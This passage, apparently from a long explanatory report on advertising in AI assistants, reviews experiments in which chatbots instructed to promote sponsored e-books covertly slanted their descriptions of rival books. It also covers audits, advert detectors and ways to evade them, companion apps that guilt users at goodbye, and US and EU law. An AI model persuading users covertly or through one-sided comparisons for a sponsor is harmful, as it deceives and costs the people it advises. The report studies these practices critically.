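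The paper lists other limits. Participants weren't spending their own money, they chose only e-books, and they used the shop once. Real advertisers would also match products to customers, which could make the persuasion stronger, but also less harmful if the matches are good. The experiment is less reassuring about the sponsored flight at twice the price, because a customer steered to that flight pays more. People may also check a $1,350 flight more carefully than a free novel, and no one has run a comparable experiment with purchases of that size.

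### What a label leaves unmarked

Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower when people saw both the label and the warning. The difference was not statistically significant. Allowing for chance, the true change could be anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the experiment can't rule out a useful effect. The researchers also recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one, so this wasn't a clean randomised comparison.

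Even at the hopeful end of that range, persuasion would have remained powerful, because the label appeared beside one book while the chatbot slanted its descriptions of all five. A reader who saw "Sponsored" could discount the enthusiasm for that book, but nothing flagged the chatbot's remark that a rival started slowly, or its dull sentence about another book the reader might have loved. The chatbots used nearly the same tactics with labels as without them.

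A fuller notice might state that the shop had told the chatbot to make one book sound better and the others worse. Nobody has tested such a notice. The debriefing came closest, and people in the labelled group reacted to it as strongly as people who had seen no warning, so they had apparently learned something from it that the labels had not conveyed. But even readers who know about the slant can't easily correct for it, because they don't know what the chatbot would otherwise have said about the rival books.

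Labelled persuasion also outsold hidden persuasion by 15 points, because a chatbot that doesn't have to avoid suspicion can push harder. A rule that required only a label would therefore leave a company free to use one of the most effective methods in the experiment. (What the law actually requires is a separate question.)

These results apply much better to OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, where a user talks to a chatbot that an advertiser pays for, than to the labelled box below ChatGPT's answers. A label on a Sponsored Agent identifies the seller, but the user still has to judge every comparison the agent makes. The results are not evidence against the labelled box, because if ChatGPT's answer really is independent, the label marks all of the advertising and the user can ignore it.

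### Separating advice from promotion

If the problem comes from having one model both advise and sell, a company could use a model with no sales target for advice and put promotion elsewhere. Salvi and colleagues recommend this separation but did not set out to test it, although their chat placement condition comes close. In that condition, the system prompt told the model to ignore which books were sponsored, and the model described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same language. People chose the sponsored books only 26.8% of the time, even though those books still came first.

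That is encouraging, since most of the influence disappeared along with the sales instruction. But it would also remove most of what advertisers might pay for, so companies have a reason to let the separation weaken. Payment could still affect retrieval, too. Customers can't check any of this from outside, so the separation needs some form of audit.

### What an auditor could see

Salvi and colleagues also propose independent audits of system prompts and models' behaviour. Their data suggest that an auditor could detect promotion that customers miss. A customer sees one conversation and doesn't know which books are sponsored, but an auditor with a list of sponsors and a few hundred conversations could compare how the chatbot describes sponsored and unsponsored products.

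Hidden persuasion fooled most customers, but that auditor would probably have detected it. Although the instructions asked for descriptions of similar length, sponsored books still got 29 more words on average, and rivals got caveats 38 percentage points more often. Software could do most of the reading, since the three language models that looked for tactics agreed closely with human experts.

Real sponsors would make an audit harder. In the experiment, sponsors were assigned to books at random, so any consistent difference in treatment came from the promotion. In an ordinary shop, a sponsor's product may deserve its warm description, so the auditor would need the unpaid answers from Qiu and Mei's formula. Only the company can provide those answers and the list of sponsors, so this kind of audit depends on a regulator or a contract that gives the auditor access.

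### Software that spots adverts

An advert blocker that scans the assistant's answers could give users some protection without the company's help. Ordinary blockers mostly detect the web addresses that adverts come from, which doesn't work when the advert is a sentence in the reply. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained seven detectors on answers from Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and two other AI search services, including some answers into which language models had inserted adverts.

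The researchers then tested how advertisers might evade the detectors. They had old and new models rewrite the adverts in four styles, each either open or covert and appealing to either emotion or reason. Covert adverts were harder to detect, and adverts that gave rational reasons usually were too. An advert that mentions a product calmly as one option among several looks much like ordinary advice.

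The best detector, which judged each word in the context of the whole answer, missed 3 of 1,904 adverts in the original test and only 22 in its worst test. It raised only about ten false alarms on 4,316 answers without adverts. A simpler detector, light enough to run on a cheap phone, fell from catching 91% of the adverts to 43%. That drop matters because people may want to check for adverts on their own phones rather than send every private conversation to someone else's server.

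If only one answer in a thousand contained an advert, even the best detector would raise more than two false alarms for every correct one. It was much worse at finding exactly where an advert began and ended. For the covert adverts with rational reasons, it marked only about 70% of the pieces precisely, so a blocker that cut out the marked text might remove useful advice or leave part of the pitch behind. Advertisers could also test their wording against any public detector before using it.

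A more basic limit is that Heineking and colleagues tested only adverts that a model added to a finished answer. They plan to study answers that a sponsor has influenced from the start. The Princeton chatbots wrote answers of that kind, and a detector might well have flagged their superlatives. A mild warning that a rival novel starts slowly would be much harder to detect, because it doesn't advertise anything and may even be true.

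## What the law treats as deceptive or manipulative

Most of the law that applies to adverts in AI assistants predates the assistants. The United States and the European Union both prohibit companies from misleading customers, even unintentionally. Their laws are much less clear about pressure that creates no false beliefs, and about advice that is accurate but one-sided, such as a chatbot pointing out that a rival novel starts slowly.

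### Deception in American law

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce but doesn't define deception. In a letter to Congress that still guides its cases, the FTC (1983) gave deception three elements:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead people. The FTC does not have to show that it actually misled anyone.
2. It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
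3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

Under the second element, companies aren't liable for far-fetched misreadings. A baker may sell pastry made in America as "Danish pastry" even if a few customers think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company addresses a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. An assistant addresses one person at a time, and nobody has settled which group that person belongs to. If the assistant knows that a user is deep in debt, the fair test is probably how a reasonable person in debt would respond.

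The FTC judges the overall impression an ad gives, so an ad with a false headline may be deceptive even if its small print is accurate. The FTC generally doesn't act against puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously. "A relaxed start to the weekend" is puffery on an airline's poster, but less clearly so in a comparison that a traveller asked for. The FTC has rejected a puffery defence for a television aerial advertised as an "electronic miracle".

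### Adverts that look like something else

An advert can also deceive people about what it is. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016) treats an advert as deceptive if its format leads people to think it is independent or impartial and that belief is likely to affect what they do. In one early case, a television advert for a brand of sunglasses was presented as a programme called "Consumer Challenge" investigating whether the sunglasses were a rip-off.

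The closest precedent for AI assistants is paid search results. The FTC reasons that people expect a search engine to rank pages by relevance, so a company deceives them if it sells places in the ranking without clear disclosure. People who ask an assistant for the best hotel surely expect the same, and perhaps more.

A labelled advert can still be deceptive. In 1967 the FTC considered a newspaper column of restaurant write-ups that were really adverts. It recommended the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type, but warned that an advert could copy a news article so exactly that the word became meaningless. The experiments in which most readers overlooked labels suggest that this warning was justified. A disclosure can also come too late. Encyclopedia sellers once got into people's homes by posing as researchers, and the FTC holds that such a visit can break the law even if the seller later admits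 the truth. A chatbot that gives friendly advice for ten minutes before revealing its sponsor could be deceptive for the same reason.

### Why a true but slanted recommendation is hard

Suppose an assistant labels a guesthouse as sponsored and describes it warmly, but describes its rivals in flat, accurate sentences. The FTC would have to identify a false impression to call this deceptive.

The FTC could start with the recommendation itself. Opinions are usually lawful, but it can act against one that misrepresents its basis. "This is the best hotel for you" implies that somebody compared the hotels on their merits. If someone paid for the recommendation and nothing reveals the payment, that implication is false. If a label reveals it, the company can reply that it disclosed the basis.

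The FTC could also object to what the assistant left out. It accepts that an omission isn't deceptive just because the missing information would help consumers. The omission must make a claim, or a reasonable expectation, misleading. Consumers don't expect a hotel's own website to list its rivals' good points, but they may well expect an assistant to do so, in which case the same omission could be deceptive. This depends on whether reasonable users see the assistant as a salesperson or an adviser, and the FTC might need survey evidence to prove which.

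A system prompt could make deception easier to prove by showing what the company intended. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the company intended it, and that an implied claim is material if the company meant to make it. An instruction to make rivals sound worse without arousing suspicion would be very hard for the company to explain.

### Unfairness

A practice can be unlawful because it is unfair, even if it deceives no one. Under a test Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

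Small losses can add up to a substantial injury. If an assistant steers two million people to rooms that cost $5 more for nothing extra, they lose $10 million in total. It is less clear whether they could have avoided the loss. Users can't protect themselves from a hidden payment, but a company that labelled the room as sponsored would argue that they could have looked elsewhere.

The FTC's unfairness test applies more easily to financial harm than to emotional harm. In its 1980 policy on unfairness, the FTC said that emotional harm would not ordinarily be enough to make a practice unfair. A companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye would therefore be a difficult case, unless the guilt also led them to spend money or damaged their health.

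### Rules on reviews, synthetic performers and companions

Since October 2024, a more specific federal rule has banned reviews and testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. It covers reviews written by AI, so the invented customer's praise for a coat after "two winters" would clearly break it. Companies that knowingly break the rule risk penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

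The rule poses less risk to companies that make writing tools. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI tool could write detailed reviews from very little input, but the agency set aside its order in December 2025. The FTC is therefore more likely to pursue a shop that posts fake reviews than the company whose model wrote them.

A New York law that took effect in June 2026 covers the AI-generated woman in the coat picture. Advertisers who know that an advert contains a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated figure that looks like a human performer but isn't a recognisable person, must disclose this conspicuously, even if the picture shows the coat accurately. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Audio adverts are exempt.

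States have also begun to regulate companion chatbots. New York requires operators to remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person. California requires a notice when a reasonable user might think the chatbot is human, and regular break reminders for users the operator knows are minors. Both states require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and California lets people harmed by a violation sue. Neither law bans the clingy farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Legislators removed a restriction on unpredictable rewards from an early draft of California's law.

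Utah law requires a mental health chatbot that promotes a product in conversation to clearly identify the advert and any sponsorship. The company may not use what the user has typed to choose or tailor an advert, unless the advert is for the chatbot itself. ChatGPT's method of matching adverts to the conversation would be illegal in a mental health chatbot.

### The EU's rules for traders and platforms

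The EU's main law on selling to consumers, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, blacklists some practices as always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. Other practices are unlawful if they are misleading or aggressive and likely to make the average consumer make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A general clause also prohibits conduct that falls short of professional care and distorts people's choices.

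The directive deals with slanted advice more directly than American law does. A practice can mislead even when its facts are correct, if the overall presentation is likely to deceive. Hiding a commercial purpose is a misleading omission unless the purpose is obvious from the context. The blacklist also includes providing search results without clearly disclosing paid adverts or payments for a higher ranking. Because the directive defines ranking without regard to the technology, a chatbot's list of hotels probably counts as one, but it is less certain that a single recommendation within a paragraph does.

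Aggressive practices include undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to pressure someone so that they can't decide properly. Authorities can consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the person's judgement. That might protect someone with a severe phobia from an assistant that uses the phobia to sell a flight, but perhaps not someone who is just nervous.

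The Digital Services Act adds duties for online platforms. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It excludes practices that the directive or EU data protection law already covers, so it does not apply to most dark patterns in shopping. Article 26 requires platforms to mark each advert, identify on whose behalf it is shown and who paid for it, and explain the main reasons the user is seeing it. It also forbids targeting based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health or religion.

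Both articles apply only to online platforms, which store what users provide and spread it to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. A chatbot that writes a private answer for one person does not clearly fit that definition. Classifying it as a search engine would not make the articles apply, because search engines have different duties under the Act.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

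Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is the only one of these laws that bans manipulation by AI as such. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A violation requires all of the following:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
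3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but an effect alone satisfies the third element. This matters when a model has learned to hint at scarcity because anxious customers book more often. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines suggest that the ban can apply to techniques a system learns in training, but they aren't binding.

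The threshold of significant harm excludes most advertising. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on physical health, mental health or finances, and adds that ordinary advertising that complies with other laws is not in itself manipulative. Steering someone to a dull novel or a room that costs €20 too much would fall far short of the threshold. Covertly pushing a desperate person into a ruinous loan might meet it, and so might an AI companion that manipulates a vulnerable user into stopping their medication. The Act also mentions harm to groups, but it is unclear whether a loss of €20 each for a million people would be significant. A related ban in Article 5(1)(b), with the same threshold, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

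### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would fill some of these gaps. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change or reject it. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments, cite a timetable under which the whole act would bind companies by 2030 at the latest.

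The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal the 2005 directive and move its substance into a regulation, which would apply directly instead of needing a national law in each of the 27 member states. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the change is partly about enforcement, because the Commission can itself enforce only rules that apply directly. Under the proposal, the Commission could investigate widespread violations across the EU and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. National authorities would continue to handle other cases.

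Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, whether or not a chatbot counts as a platform. A court may still need to decide whether a chatbot's sentences are part of its "interface". Ten dark patterns would also join the blacklist. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups, and notes that the Commission could extend the list without a new law.

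For addictive design, Article 17 would mainly require companies to let users turn features off. It names autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain AI interactions. The Commission considered having such features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting companies' business models. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written by an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the result to cookie banners, which leave users to protect themselves through tiresome menus. Among people who wanted EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% preferred to opt in to these features. Those respondents were not a neutral sample, but people's tendency to keep default settings is a good reason to expect that few will find the switch.

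The proposal would also confirm that continuing to use a service can be a commercial decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). That would help in a case against a companion app whose pleading messages keep people chatting, because the authority wouldn't have to show that anyone bought something.

Apple, Google and TikTok argued during the consultation that existing law already deals with these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but notes that the practices spread anyway because authorities had to prove unfairness case by case. A blacklist would make familiar tricks easier to punish, but it would help less with a chatbot that produces a new form of pressure in each conversation.

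### Agents with a conflict of interest

Article 26 of the proposal covers software that can make contracts for consumers. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, users would choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain contracts (such as those above a set price) or none. Whatever they chose, the agent would have to ask for confirmation whenever its provider was being paid to propose a contract or had a conflict of interest with the seller. With the user's permission, an agent funded by subscriptions could book a hotel without asking, but not if its provider earned a commission on the booking.

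This gives companies a reason to offer agents without commissions, which a labelling rule alone does not. It still wouldn't require the agent to propose the best hotel, or to reveal which one it would have chosen without the commission. People who have to confirm every booking may also stop reading the notices.

Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, welcomes the rules, saying they fill a gap left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the Commission's impact assessment drew on Busch's research, so his view isn't entirely independent. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

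Several points about agents are unclear. Dolejš reports the law firm Bristows' view that the definition, which doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, could include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. It is less clear whether it would cover an assistant that recommends a hotel but leaves the booking to the traveller. It is also unclear what happens when the commission goes to the operator of a tool the agent uses, as with many of the adverts that Pouryousef and colleagues found, and the agent's provider earns nothing. Article 26 does not cover financial services, so it would not help a person whom an agent signs up for a payday loan.

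Existing laws would also take precedence over the proposal where they overlap. Domínguez de Olazábal wants legislators to clarify how the proposal fits with the Digital Services Act, and whether a company accused of manipulation could use its off switch as a defence.

### Three answers about a hotel

As of early December 2026, no American or European authority appears to have published a decision on paid content in an AI assistant's answers, so applying the law to assistants involves some prediction. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from them, as part of an inquiry that did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

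Suppose a guesthouse pays the company behind an assistant, and a traveller asks the assistant for a quiet hotel in Lisbon. The assistant recommends the hotels it would have recommended anyway and shows the guesthouse below them in a box marked as an advert. Both legal systems allow this if the label is easy to see and the claims in the box are true. The company would be in legal trouble if the payment also affected the answer above the box, because the label encourages the traveller to think that everything outside the box is independent.

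In the second answer, the assistant names the guesthouse as the best choice and never mentions the payment. This is almost certainly unlawful in both systems. It fits the FTC's reasoning on paid search results, and in the EU it is a misleading omission and possibly a blacklisted practice. The guesthouse's excellence would be a poor defence, since the traveller might have chosen differently if they had known about the payment. The AI Act's ban probably wouldn't apply, because nobody suffers significant harm. It is harder to determine who is legally responsible, because the guesthouse paid, a travel company may have written the system prompt, and a third company may have built the model without knowing about the payment or the prompt.

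The third answer labels the guesthouse as sponsored and warns that guests have complained about noise at a rival hotel, but omits similar complaints about the guesthouse. The complaints about the rival are real, but a traveller would reasonably conclude that the guesthouse is quieter. American law can treat this as a misleading half-truth, and the EU directive can treat it as a misleading presentation of correct facts. The label discloses the payment but doesn't correct the false conclusion. In the United States, the rival could also sue under the Lanham Act for false or misleading advertising. EU rules on comparative advertising require an objective comparison and forbid denigrating competitors.

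The law is least settled when the assistant mentions no complaints but makes the rival hotel sound dull. An authority would have to show that people who see "sponsored" beside one hotel still take the descriptions of the others as impartial. Participants' reactions to the debriefing in the Princeton e-book experiment are some evidence that they do.
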